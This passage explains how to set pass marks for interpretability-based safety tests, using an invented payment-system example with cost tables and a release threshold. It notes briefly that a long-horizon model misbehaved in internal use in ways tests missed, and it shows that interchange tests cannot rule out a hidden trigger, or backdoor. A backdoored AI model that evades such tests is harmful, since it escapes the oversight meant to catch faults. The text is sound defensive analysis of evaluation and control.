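A mistaken evaluation can lead a developer to release a faulty system or hold back a sound one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. Precautions have drawbacks too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and that stricter security has delayed research.

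In an invented example, a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the payment system is faulty. Holding back a sound system costs $200,000. Releasing a faulty one costs $20 million, or $500,000 if spending caps and monitoring limit the damage. A pass mark of 95 per cent IIA lets through 90 per cent of sound systems and 30 per cent of faulty ones. A pass mark of 99 per cent lets through 60 per cent of sound systems and 5 per cent of faulty ones. The table shows the average cost of each policy.

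| Policy | Faulty release costs $20 million | Faulty release costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without an interchange test | $4,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Release if IIA is at least 95% | $1,216,000 | $46,000 |
| Release if IIA is at least 99% | $264,000 | $69,000 |
| Do not release | $160,000 | $160,000 |

If a faulty release would cost $20 million, the stricter pass mark is much better than the looser one, but not releasing the system is cheaper than using either. If other safeguards limit the damage to $500,000, the looser pass mark is best because the stricter one rejects too many sound systems. The right pass mark therefore depends on those safeguards as well as on the test.

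More generally, if a wrong alarm costs D and a wrong pass costs L, release is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault, after all the evidence, is below

D / (D + L).

This limit is about 1 per cent for a loss of $20 million and 29 per cent for a loss of $500,000. After a pass at 99 per cent IIA, the chance of a fault is still about 2 per cent, which is too high in the first case but well below the limit in the second.

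Raising the pass mark doesn't help against a fault that the test can't detect. The reviewer in the earlier example put the chance of a general rule at 50 per cent and the chance of a trigger at 5 per cent. Even if interchange tests ruled out the remaining possibility, memorisation, the chance of a trigger would be 5/55, or about 9 per cent. More interchange tests on inputs without the trigger could never bring it down to 1 per cent. The reviewer would need either other evidence, such as an audit, or controls that limit the harm a hidden fault could do.

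A low IIA may reflect only a poor map, so the developers should remove the claim about the mechanism from the safety case and check whether the remaining argument is strong enough. But whatever the average score, if even one swap makes the system approve a payment that the algorithm would refuse, they should look for an ordinary request that produces the same approval.
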